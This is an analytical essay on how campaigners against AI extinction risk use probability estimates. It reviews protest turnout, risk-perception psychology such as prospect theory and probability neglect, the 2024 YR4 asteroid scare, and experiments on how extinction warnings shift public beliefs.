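The campaign group ControlAI relies on named people more than on surveys. Its website has a long page of quotations from company heads, scientists and public figures, and most contain no probability. In some of the others, Dario Amodei of Anthropic gives a 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly", Elon Musk gives 10 to 20 percent for killer robots annihilating humanity, and Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, gives 12 percent. Hinton puts the danger above 50 percent, and adds that he doesn't usually say so because other people think it is lower. These estimates concern different events. A quotation from Amodei still has a force that a survey median lacks, because he runs a company that builds the technology and the quotation can't be criticised for a low response rate.

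The best-known warning of 2023 contained no number. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published the one-sentence call to make extinction risk from AI a global priority, which 70 percent of US voters endorsed in a poll that year. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, as did many researchers with widely differing estimates of the risk. If Anyone Builds It lists about 20 percent for Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited scientists in the world, 70 percent for the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, and over 80 percent for Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center. It is hard to think of a figure that all of them could have endorsed. Leaving it out produced a very broad coalition, but it also let each reader decide how large the risk was.

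*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, takes the opposite course with a near-certainty in its title. The certainty is conditional, however. A person who is 95 percent sure that superintelligence would kill everyone, and who thinks there is a 50 percent chance that governments prevent anyone from building it, has a p(doom) of 47.5 percent. With an 89 percent chance of prevention, the figure falls to about 10. "Everyone dies" and "10 percent" can thus be the same person's opinion. The conditional version has the advantage of telling readers what would have to happen to avoid the disaster. (The book's website denies that Yudkowsky is 99.999 percent confident and calls that degree of confidence insane.)

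This is also why the website objects to p(doom) figures, though it quotes a page of them. One person may give a high number because they think catastrophe is unavoidable, and another because they think people could avoid it but won't. A public that hears only the number may assume catastrophe is unavoidable and give up, which would make it more likely. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, expects the reverse. In a June 2025 remark that ControlAI quotes, he says that if p(doom) is really high, humanity will at some point unite to prevent the catastrophe, so the risk is partly "self-modulating". Neither the website nor Pichai offers evidence on whether a frightening estimate mobilises people or paralyses them.

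### Who turned up

There are few counts of protesters from before 2025. *Tomorrow the largest AI safety protest ever*, an announcement from October 2023, lists simultaneous protests by PauseAI and its partners in seven places in six countries, but it predates the protests and so has no attendance figures. Stop AI's blockades depended on a few people who were willing to go to jail. Two of its organisers planned to be arrested repeatedly at OpenAI's gate in 2024 and to argue in court that they had acted to prevent a greater harm. In September 2025 one of the two, Guido Reichstadter, went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco, and the filmmaker Michaël Trazzi did the same outside Google DeepMind in London.

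The London protests are the best documented. *One year of PauseAI UK* (2026), the group's account of its own growth, gives an early figure for its largest protest. Several people published counts of the march through King's Cross on 28 February 2026. One of them, a volunteer who wrote *March Against the Machines* (2026) for Extinction Rebellion UK, remembered marching with thousands.

| When | Protest | Attendance | Who gave the figure |
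|---|---|---|---|
| By about spring 2025 | PauseAI UK's largest until then | Fewer than 50 | PauseAI UK |
| Summer 2025 | PauseAI protest | A few dozen | Transformer |
| February 2026 | King's Cross march | More than 300 | PauseAI |
| February 2026 | Same march | About 300 at its peak | Transformer |
| February 2026 | Same march and the assembly after it | 500 over the day | Pull the Plug |
| February 2026 | Same march | "Thousands" | Extinction Rebellion UK volunteer |

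The volunteer's figure is almost certainly too high, since the organisers had an incentive to publish a high count and still gave a much lower one. The counts of 300 and 500 could both be right, because some people came for only part of the day.

Attendance rose about sixfold in roughly a year, partly because PauseAI UK organised the march with Pull the Plug, a new group that campaigns against the present harms of AI. PauseAI UK says the two groups turned out in equal numbers, which would mean about 150 people came from PauseAI, roughly three times its previous highest turnout. PauseAI's membership is harder to establish. In February 2026 it described itself as active in more than 14 countries, but that could mean thousands of members or only a few in each country. About 60 volunteers from around the world came to its first training conference, in London in June 2025.

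PauseAI UK says that attendance has doubled about every seven months and hopes the trend will continue. At that rate, it would take nearly seven years to grow from 300 marchers to the million it imagines in Westminster. A reader commenting on *One year of PauseAI UK* similarly estimates that it would take about six years to reach the 10,000 dedicated volunteers the group would like. The group's scenario for reaching a million marchers involves both steady growth and an AI disaster, short of extinction, that makes millions of people feel their lives are threatened.

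These records contain no evidence linking turnout to the use of a number. PauseAI UK attributes its growth to advances in AI, arguing that each person needs a certain amount of evidence before becoming concerned and that better AI pushes more people past that point. The timing partly supports this view. Harris and Raskin had made the 10 percent claim famous by the spring of 2023, but two years later the group had still not drawn 50 people to a protest. An unchanged slogan can't by itself explain a sudden rise in turnout, although it may have needed time to spread. None of the marchers Transformer quoted in 2026 mentioned a probability. One man who feared extinction doubted that current models could cause a catastrophe, and said he was alarmed by how fast the technology had developed.

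The group's recruiting method suggests another explanation. PauseAI UK finds it much easier to get people to sign up for a conference or talk than for a protest, so it holds the two close together and directs the audience to the protest. Some marchers may therefore have come because they were already at a conference or talk when someone asked them.

An organiser with a large mailing list could test directly whether the expert estimate affects turnout by including it in only half of the invitations. Suppose each half has 10,000 addresses and 100 people turn up from the group that wasn't given the estimate. About 130 would have to come from the other group for the organiser to rule out chance with the usual 95 percent confidence. Those turnouts would be hard to reach for a movement whose largest march drew 300 people.

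## How people respond to small stated probabilities of catastrophe

A 10 percent chance of human extinction means 800 million expected deaths. This figure is the number of people who could die, about 8 billion, multiplied by the 0.1 probability that they do. It is not a forecast, because in this gamble either everyone dies or no one does, but it is useful for comparing different kinds of danger. Road accidents kill roughly 1.2 million people a year, so by this measure a 10 percent extinction risk is as bad as more than 650 years of road deaths, and a 1 percent risk is as bad as more than 65 years.

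Few people's alarm comes close to rising in proportion to the probability of a catastrophe. If it did, a 10 percent chance would alarm them ten times as much as a 1 percent chance. *Probability Neglect* (Sunstein, 2002) describes a study in which people were willing to pay the same average insurance premium whether the risk was 1 in 100,000, 1 in a million or 1 in 10 million. In another, people would pay only 20 percent more to reduce the risk of a serious injury by 12 in 100,000 than by 4 in 100,000, although the first reduction is three times as large.

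Most people have never had a reason to tell 1 in 100,000 from 1 in a million, so such numbers mean little to them. Ten percent is more familiar, since everyone has experienced things that happen about one time in ten. The insurance results therefore don't show that a listener will treat 1 percent and 10 percent alike. Experiments with gambles provide better evidence on that range.

### What a 10 percent chance weighs in a decision

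The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, asked 25 graduate students to choose between gambles and sure amounts of money. By varying the sure amount, they found the point at which each student considered it equal to the gamble. The students behaved as if they multiplied each outcome by a "decision weight" instead of its probability. For a gamble with a single possible loss, the weight is

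w(p) = p^g / (p^g + (1 − p)^g)^(1/g)

where p is the stated probability and g is a number that Tversky and Kahneman estimated from the choices. If g is 1, the weight equals the probability. Their median estimate for losses was 0.69, which makes small probabilities count for more than their face value and large ones for less. This is probability weighting.

For a 10 percent chance, 0.1 to the power 0.69 is 0.204 and 0.9 to the same power is 0.930. Their sum is 1.134, which raised to the power 1/0.69 is 1.200. Dividing 0.204 by 1.200 gives a weight of 0.17. The table lists the weights beside the students' median answers for a possible loss of $200.

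| Stated probability | Weight | Expected loss on $200 | Sure loss students considered equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.04 | $2 | $3 |
| 5% | 0.11 | $10 | Not asked |
| 10% | 0.17 | $20 | $23 |
| 50% | 0.45 | $100 | $89 |

Someone who gives a 10 percent chance a weight of 0.17 still believes the chance is 10 percent, but is willing to give up more to avoid it than the expected value would justify. On this evidence, a campaigner who quotes 10 percent can hope for a stronger reaction than the probability alone warrants. However, raising the number increases the reaction less than proportionally. When the median in the AI Impacts surveys doubled from 5 to 10 percent, the corresponding weight rose by only about half.

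The students' dollar answers varied more with the odds than the weights do. They would pay nearly eight times as much to avoid a 10 percent chance of a loss as a 1 percent chance, and nearly four times as much to avoid a 50 percent chance as a 10 percent chance. People evidently do notice the difference between these probabilities when the sums are modest and the odds are clear. The formula is least reliable at 1 percent, since Tversky and Kahneman claim a good fit only between 5 and 95 percent. They warn that people may greatly overweight a very small chance or ignore it.

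The shape of the curve also affects support for policies. Reducing a risk from 10 to 5 percent lowers the weight people give it by 0.06, while removing the remaining 5 percent lowers it by 0.11. A measure that halves the danger would therefore get about a third of the response to one that ends it. Sunstein describes the same preference for certainty, with people caring far more about cutting a risk from 1 percent to zero than from 4 percent to 3. If this applies to AI, a complete ban is easier to argue for than a licensing rule, provided that the public believes a ban would work.

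### Why extinction may be different

The largest loss in these gambles was a hypothetical $400. High stakes alone may not change the pattern much. Tversky and Kahneman describe an experiment in Beijing in which students could earn about three times their normal monthly income, and still valued a 5 percent chance of winning at some three times its expected value. But that experiment involved winning money, not a risk of death. Tversky and Kahneman predict caution about small chances of loss only when the outcomes are not extreme.

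The odds also differ from those in a gamble, where participants know the exact probability and have no reason to dispute it. Hinton admits that nobody knows how to estimate the chance that AI kills everyone. People generally prefer to bet on an urn with a known mix of colours than on one with an unknown mix, and Tversky and Kahneman suspected that different kinds of uncertainty need different weighting functions. Sunstein adds that it may be sensible to focus on the worst case when nobody can assign a probability. A listener who ignores the "10 percent" and reacts to "everyone dies" therefore may not be making a mistake.

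A person who hears a slogan about AI also cannot eliminate the risk of extinction by accepting a sure loss. The students could avoid the danger they were asked about, as the plane passenger could, and their answers measured how much they would give up to do so. For someone without that option, a high decision weight might produce worry but no action.

### When fear drives out the odds

If an outcome is frightening enough, people may react to it while barely registering how likely it is. Sunstein calls this probability neglect. His main evidence is an experiment in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* (Rottenstreich and Hsee, 2001), which asked people to imagine a study with some chance of a bad outcome and to say how much they would pay to avoid taking part. The bad outcome was a $20 penalty for some people and a short, painful but harmless electric shock for others.

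| Bad outcome | Median payment to avoid a 1% chance | Median payment to avoid a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| $20 penalty | $1 | $18 |
| Electric shock | $7 | $10 |

Payments to avoid the penalty closely followed its probability, but payments to avoid the shock rose by less than half when the probability rose 99-fold. *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* attributes this to people's feelings about an outcome, which depend mainly on what could happen and much less on the odds. In *Risk as Feelings*, Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues (2001) develop the idea into a general alternative to theories in which people decide by calculation. Responses to the risk of extinction should show the same pattern clearly, since few outcomes are more frightening.

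The shock experiment is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. In a companion study with 40 participants, Rottenstreich and Hsee offered a hypothetical choice between $50 and a kiss from a favourite film star. Seventy percent chose the kiss when each prize had a 1 percent chance, but only 35 percent did when each was certain. Klein and colleagues (2018) repeated this study with 7,218 people in *Many Labs 2*. This time 47 percent chose the kiss at a 1 percent chance and 51 percent when it was certain, a small difference in the opposite direction. FORRT's replication database lists no other attempt to replicate *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*. Klein and colleagues did not test the shock question, so that result still stands, but the theory behind it failed a much larger test.

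Real shocks also produced a different result. In *A shocking experiment*, Berns, Capra and colleagues (2007) attached electrodes to the feet of 37 volunteers and had them choose between, for example, a one-in-six chance of a strong shock and a one-in-three chance of a weaker one. Anyone who ignored probability would always have picked the weaker shock, but the volunteers weighed pain against probability much as Tversky and Kahneman's students had done with money. The median estimate of g was 0.685. However, the two probabilities appeared side by side on a screen, which makes them hard to overlook, whereas a slogan presents only one number. The lowest probability tested was 17 percent, so the experiment doesn't show whether people who dread an outcome distinguish a 1 percent chance from a 10 percent chance.

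Sunstein tried to isolate the effect of fear by asking 83 law students what they would pay to remove a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. The risk was 1 in a million for some and 1 in 100,000 for others. Half of each group also read that the cancer was gruesome and "eats away at the internal organs". The tenfold increase in risk raised the average payment from $71 to $194 with the plain description and from $133 to $241 with the gruesome one.

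Sunstein emphasises that the first increase is 173 percent and the second 81 percent. But the increases in dollars were similar, at $123 and $108, and the difference between the percentages was not statistically significant. The experiment is good evidence that people respond far less than proportionally to the odds of cancer, but poor evidence that a vivid description is the cause.

Sunstein and Richard Zeckhauser later revisited the same evidence in *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities* and claimed, more cautiously, that a dreaded scenario "could swamp or at least temper" large differences in probability. "Temper" seems to fit the evidence better than "swamp".

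### Worry and choice can come apart

In one study that Sunstein describes, people named the highest price they would pay for risky investments. Their prices depended on the probability of a loss, but their reported worry hardly did. In other studies he describes, volunteers waited through a countdown for a possible electric shock. Their bodies reacted more when they expected a stronger shock, but not when a shock was more likely.

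If people react similarly to warnings about AI, raising the stated risk from 1 percent to 10 percent may barely change how worried they are but still affect their choices when they have to give something up. Sunstein suggests that people pay more attention to probability when they can see the downsides of ignoring it. A pause in AI development has obvious downsides, such as delayed medicines, so people may give the number more weight in a debate about a pause than when they read a frightening headline. A poll that measures only worry would not detect this effect.

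Anger at those responsible for a risk may matter more than the size of the risk. Sunstein reports experiments that compared nuclear waste, which makes people angry at those responsible, with radon, a natural gas that seeps into houses. Even when the two risks were identical, people felt more threatened by the waste and were keener to act. Outrage had almost as much effect as a 4,000-fold difference in risk. After researchers explained the figures with comparisons, it still had nearly as much effect as a 2,000-fold difference. AI resembles nuclear waste more than radon, because identifiable companies are building it. A campaigner might therefore gain more by naming who imposes the danger than by citing a higher estimate of it.

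Sunstein advises governments that want to raise concern about a genuine danger to describe the worst case and leave out the statistics. That would count against the 10 percent slogan, but his advice assumes that the danger is genuine, and many people who hear that AI could kill everyone don't yet believe it. An estimate from experts gives them a reason to. Leaving out the number might make the message more frightening to people who already believe it but less convincing to everyone else.

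### People who round the risk down to zero

The average response to an unlikely loss can hide two very different groups. Sunstein describes an insurance experiment by McClelland, Schulze and Coursey, who found in 1993 that people's responses to such losses fell into two clusters. Some people treated the risk as zero and would pay little or nothing for insurance, while others would pay far more than the expected loss. If half of a group pay nothing and half pay double the expected loss, the average payment equals the expected loss, so the group looks rational even though none of its members are.

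Sunstein explains the split by suggesting that people classify a situation as safe when the risk falls below some threshold. In one study, 90 percent of people said they wouldn't wear a seat belt when told that the chance of dying in an accident was 0.00000025 per trip, or 1 in 4 million. That risk seems negligible for a single trip, but it adds up over the many thousands of trips people make in a lifetime.

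The time period a campaigner uses to state a risk could therefore affect who pays attention. A 10 percent chance of extinction within a decade is about 1 percent a year, if the risk is constant. Some people whose threshold for concern is between those two figures would dismiss the yearly figure but worry about the ten-year one. Thresholds probably also depend on the outcome. Someone who ignores a 1 percent chance of a ruined holiday may still worry about a 1 percent chance that their children die.

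### Percentages, frequencies and words

People can respond differently to the same probability when it is presented in a different format. In 2000 Paul Slovic, John Monahan and Donald MacGregor asked forensic psychologists and psychiatrists whether they would discharge a patient from a mental hospital. Of the clinicians who read that 20 out of every 100 similar patients would commit an act of violence, 41 percent refused, compared with 21 percent of those who read that such patients had a 20 percent chance of doing so. The frequency seems to make readers picture the twenty violent people, while the percentage makes them think of one person who will probably do no harm.

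"One in ten" might therefore alarm people more than "10 percent". The effect may be weaker for extinction, because there is only one humanity and so no group of ten in which to picture one dying. The plane comparison partly makes up for this, since listeners can picture one crash in ten flights.

Research is less consistent on which frequency to use, so campaigners can't safely derive a rule from it. Kimihiko Yamagishi found in 1997 that people rated a cancer that kills 1,286 out of 10,000 as riskier than one that kills 24.14 out of 100, although the second is nearly twice as deadly. They seem to have responded to the larger number of victims, which would favour "10 in 100" over "1 in 10". But Stefania Pighin and colleagues found in 2011 that people were more alarmed by a chance written as "1 in" some number than by the same chance written with a larger first number.

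Verbal descriptions of probability leave more room for interpretation than numbers do. David Budescu, Stephen Broomell and Han-Hui Por studied readers of reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which uses "very unlikely" for chances below 10 percent and "very likely" for chances above 90 percent. The readers took both phrases to mean chances much closer to 50 percent than the panel's definitions. PauseAI's "serious risk" of extinction has no official definition, so some marchers may have understood it to mean well over 10 percent.

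### From 1 to 10 to 50 percent

The patterns predict different responses when only the number in a slogan changes. The table sets the response to 10 percent at 100 and shows the responses to 1 and 50 percent relative to it. The neglect row assumes that payments rise in a straight line between the two electric shock results. The threshold row uses an invented audience in which 40 percent of people react to a 1 percent risk, 80 percent to a 10 percent risk and 90 percent to a 50 percent risk.

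| Pattern | Response to 1% | Response to 10% | Response to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to expected deaths | 10 | 100 | 500 |
| Probability weighting (g = 0.69) | 23 | 100 | 267 |
| Probability neglect | 96 | 100 | 117 |
| Thresholds (invented audience) | 50 | 100 | 113 |

If people neglect probability, campaigners lose almost nothing by quoting 1 percent, which critics would find much harder to attack. If people weight probability as they do in money gambles, 10 percent gets a response more than four times as strong as 1 percent does. Under the threshold pattern, 10 percent persuades most of the people whom 1 percent left unmoved, and quoting a higher figure adds little. An experimenter could tell the patterns apart by looking at individual answers as well as averages, because thresholds would produce a cluster of people who don't react at all.

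Format studies complicate any comparison of responses to different probabilities, though they don't predict a particular response curve. When a slogan changes from "1 in 100" to "1 in 10" to "1 in 2", the first number stays the same, so readers who focus on it will notice less of a change than if they had read percentages.

People seem unlikely to ignore the probability completely at these levels. Those who face real pain respond to its odds, and nearly everyone can tell a one-in-ten chance from an even one. More plausibly, people react strongly to the idea of extinction and adjust somewhat for the number. But none of these experiments tests whether listeners would believe the number. A person told that a die has six sides doesn't suspect the experimenter of exaggerating, but a campaigner who moves from 10 to 50 percent may lose enough credibility to offset the added alarm.

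The public also hears several numbers at once. Sunstein describes an experiment by the economist Kip Viscusi, who gave people conflicting risk information from government and industry. Participants gave more credence to the more alarming figure, whichever side it came from. This would help campaigners who say 10 percent when their opponents say 1 percent, but it would also help someone who says 99 percent, unless the audience found that figure absurd.

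### How bad people think extinction is

People also don't respond in proportion to the size of a loss, the second factor in expected value. Hsee and Rottenstreich (2004), in *Music, pandas, and muggers*, distinguish valuing something by calculation, which is sensitive to quantity, from valuing it by feeling, which is much less so. In one of their experiments, people considered a donation to save either one panda or four. They offered much more for four than for one when dots represented the pandas, but almost as much for one as for four when they saw pictures of the animals.

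Psychologists use the term numbing for a similar effect, in which saving the same number of lives seems to matter less against a larger total. In 1997 David Fetherstonhaugh, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked people to judge aid programmes that would each save 4,500 refugees from disease. Participants valued the aid more when the refugees were in a camp of 11,000 than in one of 250,000.

Because of numbing, "8 billion deaths" probably will not feel a thousand times worse than 8 million. But the experiments on numbing concern strangers, and extinction would also kill the listener and everyone they love. A person can find that terrible without grasping the number 8 billion. "Everyone you know" may be a more effective description because it directs the feeling at specific people.

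Campaigners often consider extinction much worse than an enormous death toll, because it would also prevent all future generations from existing. The philosopher Derek Parfit made this point by comparing three outcomes: peace, a war that kills 99 percent of people, and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the last two was far greater than that between the first two.

In *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber tested whether the public finds extinction uniquely bad. They asked participants to rank a future without a catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 percent of people, and one that kills everyone. Most ranked them in that order, from best to worst. The researchers then asked whether the difference was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third. They counted participants who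 chose the second and third as finding extinction uniquely bad. In the basic version, just under a quarter of British participants did so.

Other participants read altered versions. When the victims were zebras instead of humans, somewhat over 40 percent found extinction uniquely bad. Nearly half did when the catastrophe sterilised people instead of killing them. Asking participants to think about the long-term consequences also raised the share. It reached about three-quarters when they were told that humanity, if it survived, would have a very long future far better than the present.

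The participants in the basic version made no arithmetic mistake. A catastrophe that kills 80 percent of 8 billion people causes 6.4 billion deaths, and extinction adds another 1.6 billion. Anyone who counts only the people alive at the time should say the first difference is greater. The zebra and sterilisation results suggest that the horror of billions of human deaths distracts people from the loss of the future. People can value the future when something prompts them to think about it, but a short slogan usually doesn't prompt them to.

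This probably matters less for campaigns than for philosophy. The same participants thought that humanity should prevent extinction, and a 10 percent chance of 6.4 billion deaths is already reason enough to want a pause. The difference would matter if a government had to choose between preventing extinction and preventing a more likely catastrophe that kills fewer people, because most of the public might prefer the second.

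### An asteroid with a 3 percent chance of impact

In February 2025 the public heard that an asteroid, 2024 YR4, had a small chance of hitting Earth. A telescope in Chile had discovered it in late December, and astronomers calculated that it might hit on 22 December 2032. It was roughly 40 to 90 metres across by the estimates of the time, large enough to devastate a city but too small to threaten humanity. The chance of impact passed 1 percent in January. NASA's estimate peaked at 3.1 percent on 18 February, the highest it had ever recorded for an asteroid of that size or larger, and fell almost to zero within a week.

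It was normal for the calculated chance of impact to rise before it fell. Early observations leave a wide band of places where an asteroid could be on a given date, and further observations narrow that band. While Earth remains inside, it takes up a growing share of the band, so the calculated chance rises. The chance drops to zero once the band no longer includes Earth.

News organisations around the world covered each revision. *The Sorry State of AI X-Risk Advocacy, and Thoughts on Doing Better*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, cites the resulting concern as proof that ordinary people easily grasp the importance of existential risks. It offers no data, and the asteroid was not an existential risk. The heavy coverage shows that editors considered 3 percent high enough to report, but not how many readers worried or would have given anything up to reduce the danger. Nobody had to give anything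 up, since an international warning network issues a notice when an object larger than about 10 metres has more than a 1 percent chance of impact, and astronomers were already arranging more observations.

The episode is stronger evidence that attention doesn't follow expected deaths. Even if an impact would have killed everyone in a city of 10 million, a 3.1 percent chance of impact comes to only 310,000 expected deaths. The 10 percent claim about AI implies about 2,600 times as many, but public attention to the two dangers differed by far less.

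The asteroid was better suited to news coverage than the risk from AI. NASA and the European Space Agency calculated the chance of impact separately from telescope observations and got similar results, while the 10 percent for AI summarises the opinions of experts who disagree widely. The possible impact also had an exact date, and people could expect better measurements to settle whether it would happen. More research on AI may change expert opinion, but it will not settle the question within weeks.

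A changing estimate is also easier to report than a constant one. In a comment on the LessWrong essay, the founder of the Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that informs the public about such dangers, notes that Hinton made news when he raised his estimate from 10 percent to between 10 and 20 percent. Campaigners may therefore get more attention from publicising a revised estimate than from repeating an old one. But people who followed the asteroid story saw an alarming percentage disappear in a few days, and some may expect the next one to do the same.

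## Experiments with extinction warnings about AI

In randomised experiments with thousands of participants, people who read warnings that AI could end humanity became somewhat more inclined to believe that it could cause a catastrophe. There is much less evidence on whether readers then support a pause or do anything about the risk. None of the studies below varied only the stated probability, so we can't tell from them whether "10 percent" makes a warning stronger.

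### Five headlines against none

Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran the largest test. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025) reports their three experiments with 10,800 people recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The first took place in February 2024 with 3,000 Americans, the second in May with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third in June with 4,800 Americans. They preregistered all three, recording their hypotheses in advance.

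Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned each participant to one of four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short opening texts about either existential risk from AI, its immediate harms such as bias, or its benefits. A control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real news stories in the style of the New York Times so that the sets would differ in subject but not in tone.

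The experiment tested a common complaint about extinction warnings, that they distract the public from harms AI already causes. Participants rated both extinction risks and existing harms. The table compares people who read the extinction headlines with people who read no headlines.

| Belief | Experiment and scale | Effect of extinction headlines | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is capable of causing catastrophe | First, 1 to 5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
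| | Third, 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI is capable of causing immediate harms | First, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | Third, 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Immediate harms would have a large impact | Second, 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Immediate harms are likely within ten years | Second, 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
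| | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

The p-values account for the 69 hypotheses that Hoes and Gilardi tested. At the usual 5 percent threshold, about three of these would appear to be supported by chance even if headlines had no effect. After the adjustment, the extinction headlines still raised the belief that AI could cause a catastrophe in two separate samples when people answered on a five-point scale. The ten-point result was in the same direction but could be due to chance. The closest result to a distraction effect, the fall of 0.42 in the second experiment, did not recur in the third.

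An effect of 0.28 is equivalent to 28 of every 100 readers moving up one point while the others stay put. That is 7 percent of the scale's range. The effect on the ten-point scale was smaller, at about 3 percent of the range, and less certain. The shift is respectable for a few minutes' reading, but it falls far short of the alarm that campaigners hope for.

The belief that shifted was also measured rather loosely. The question asked how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" each problem, and a person can think AI capable of causing a catastrophe without expecting one. Hoes and Gilardi noticed the ambiguity after the first experiment and added separate questions about likelihood and impact, but the effects they report on beliefs about catastrophe are for capability.

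In the first experiment, the extinction headlines also made people think AI was more capable of causing immediate harms, though this effect was about two-thirds as large. Part of the headlines' effect may have been a general unease about AI. This is hard to rule out because the control group read nothing about AI.

Participants rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms than catastrophe, and more likely to cause them. They rated the impact of the two as about equal, which seems strange if catastrophe includes human extinction. The scale may partly explain this, because someone who rates the impact of misinformation 8 out of 10 has only two points left to show how much worse extinction would be.

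Hoes and Gilardi also measured outcomes closer to mobilisation. They asked whether participants supported a petition for responsible AI development and whether they would sign one, and the second experiment added support for AI policies. The article lists these outcomes but gives no results for them. The data are public on Harvard Dataverse, but an effect on signing could be hard to detect. If the first experiment's four groups were equal in size, each had 750 people. If 3 percent of the control group signed, about the rate for real petitions on AI and automation, the headlines would have had to double that rate for the experiment to detect the change reliably.

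### Fear, hope and support for regulation

A smaller experiment did report effects on policy support. In *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk*, Johanna describes a master's project at Oxford that randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or one of three articles. All three explained that future AI could lead to catastrophe through misuse or loss of control. The fear version dealt only with the dangers, the hope version emphasised promising efforts to reduce them, and the mixed version moved from fear to hope.

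The fear article raised people's assessment of existential risk the most. On a scale from 1 to 7, 9 percent of its readers chose the top answer, "extremely high", compared with 2 percent of the control group. Its readers were a third as likely as the control group to choose the lowest answer. The fear article also had the strongest effect on support for a six-month pause in some AI development.

All three articles raised support for a federal agency to regulate AI. Average support was highest among readers of the hope article, although the differences between the three articles could be due to chance. People who felt more fear supported regulation more. Readers of the hope article were less alarmed, but they found it more credible and were more inclined to think that regulation would work, which seems to have made up for their lower alarm.

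These explanations are less certain than the effects of the articles, because Johanna randomised the articles and not the emotions. People who were already worried about AI may feel more fear when they read about it and also want more regulation, even if the fear doesn't make them want it. Johanna also used only one article per tone, and a commenter from the Existential Risk Observatory pointed out that something else about the texts could have caused the differences. Johanna warns that the project tested too many things without firm hypotheses.

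The experiment's closest measure of action was whether people intended to look up more information or start a conversation about AI risk in the next six months. The fear article and the hope article both raised these intentions slightly. The effect on mobilisation is probably even smaller, because people often don't do what they intend, and joining a protest takes far more effort than talking to a friend.

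### A lecture at Harvard

Longer exposure to the argument might have a larger effect than an article. In March 2026 Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave a public lecture at Harvard based on the book. He spoke for about 13 minutes, then discussed the argument for 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, and took questions from the audience. Kestin raised counterarguments, such as the possibility that language models learn human values from their human-written training text.

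For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience before and after the event. Of about 180 people present, 89 completed both surveys. These respondents chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if companies went ahead largely unimpeded. The average estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent.

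Of the 89 people, 54 chose the same range both times, 29 chose a higher one and 6 a lower one. The median answer moved from the range of 40 to 60 percent to the range of 60 to 80 percent, but the rise of 6 points in the mean describes the change better. Because people answered in ranges, the median could only stay the same or move by a whole range, which here was 20 points.

Before the lecture, 93 percent of the 89 participants already agreed that extinction risk from AI should be a global priority, so agreement had little room to rise. Afterwards, 96 percent agreed, and the share who agreed strongly rose from 73 to 85 percent.

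Kestin and Soares calculate that the pattern of changes is 3,734 times as likely if people tended to move upwards as it is if moves up and down were equally likely. This rules out chance fairly convincingly. It does not show why people moved upwards, because the odds would be the same whether they found the speaker persuasive or wanted to please him.

A control group would have helped tell these explanations apart. The organisers could have let people sign up for two lectures, assigned them at random to hear Soares or a talk on another subject, and given everyone the same surveys. Anonymous answers reduce the pressure to conform but don't remove it, as Kestin and Soares acknowledge.

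Self-selection limits who the result applies to, though it doesn't create a rise by itself. People who spend an evening at a lecture about extinction are presumably more willing to listen to the argument than people who stay at home. The attendees also began with an average estimate of about 50 percent, three times the average among AI researchers in 2023, so most of them would have found an expert estimate of 10 percent reassuring.

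Forty attendees answered only the first survey. If people who found the talk unconvincing were more likely to leave or skip the second survey, the published rise is too high. If all forty had kept their original estimates, the average rise with them included would have been about 4 points.

Soares and Kestin were also both on the stage, and Soares was promoting a book and leading an organisation that campaigns on the book's thesis. The result therefore deserves less weight than the same result from someone with no stake in it. That doesn't make the figures wrong, and the two adapted the probability question from the AI Impacts survey, took the wording on global priority directly from the Center for AI Safety's statement, and published most of the objections above themselves.

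The less people had heard about the subject before, the more their estimates rose, which suggests that the content of the lecture mattered.

| Previous familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
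| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

If social pressure alone had caused the rise, it might have affected everyone. The arguments would be expected to affect newcomers more, since they had more to learn. But newcomers may also be quicker to defer to a confident speaker. Kestin and Soares also asked about familiarity only after the event, when people impressed by the lecture might have thought they had known very little beforehand. The fall among experts is based on two people.

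### Videos, articles and self-reported change

The Existential Risk Observatory's *Paper Summary* describes research by Alexia Georgiadis that used a similar before-and-after design with ordinary news items. She ran ten surveys of 50 people each, in which American and Dutch participants read an article or watched a video about AI risk. On average, they put the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century at 13.5 percent before and 20.3 percent after. Videos raised the estimate by about 5 points more than articles did.

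This is close to the rise at Harvard in percentage points, but from a much lower starting point. The same objection applies, because participants answered the same question twice within minutes and could easily guess which direction the researcher hoped for. Georgiadis also asked people to list likely causes of extinction before and after. Depending on the item, between 26 and 64 percent ranked AI higher or mentioned it for the first time. The lack of a control group is an especially serious problem here, because a person who has just watched a video about AI will naturally write "AI" in the next box.

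The Observatory did not measure how long the effects lasted. It cites earlier research in which about half of such effects persisted. If that applies here, an increase of 7 points would shrink to 3 or 4.

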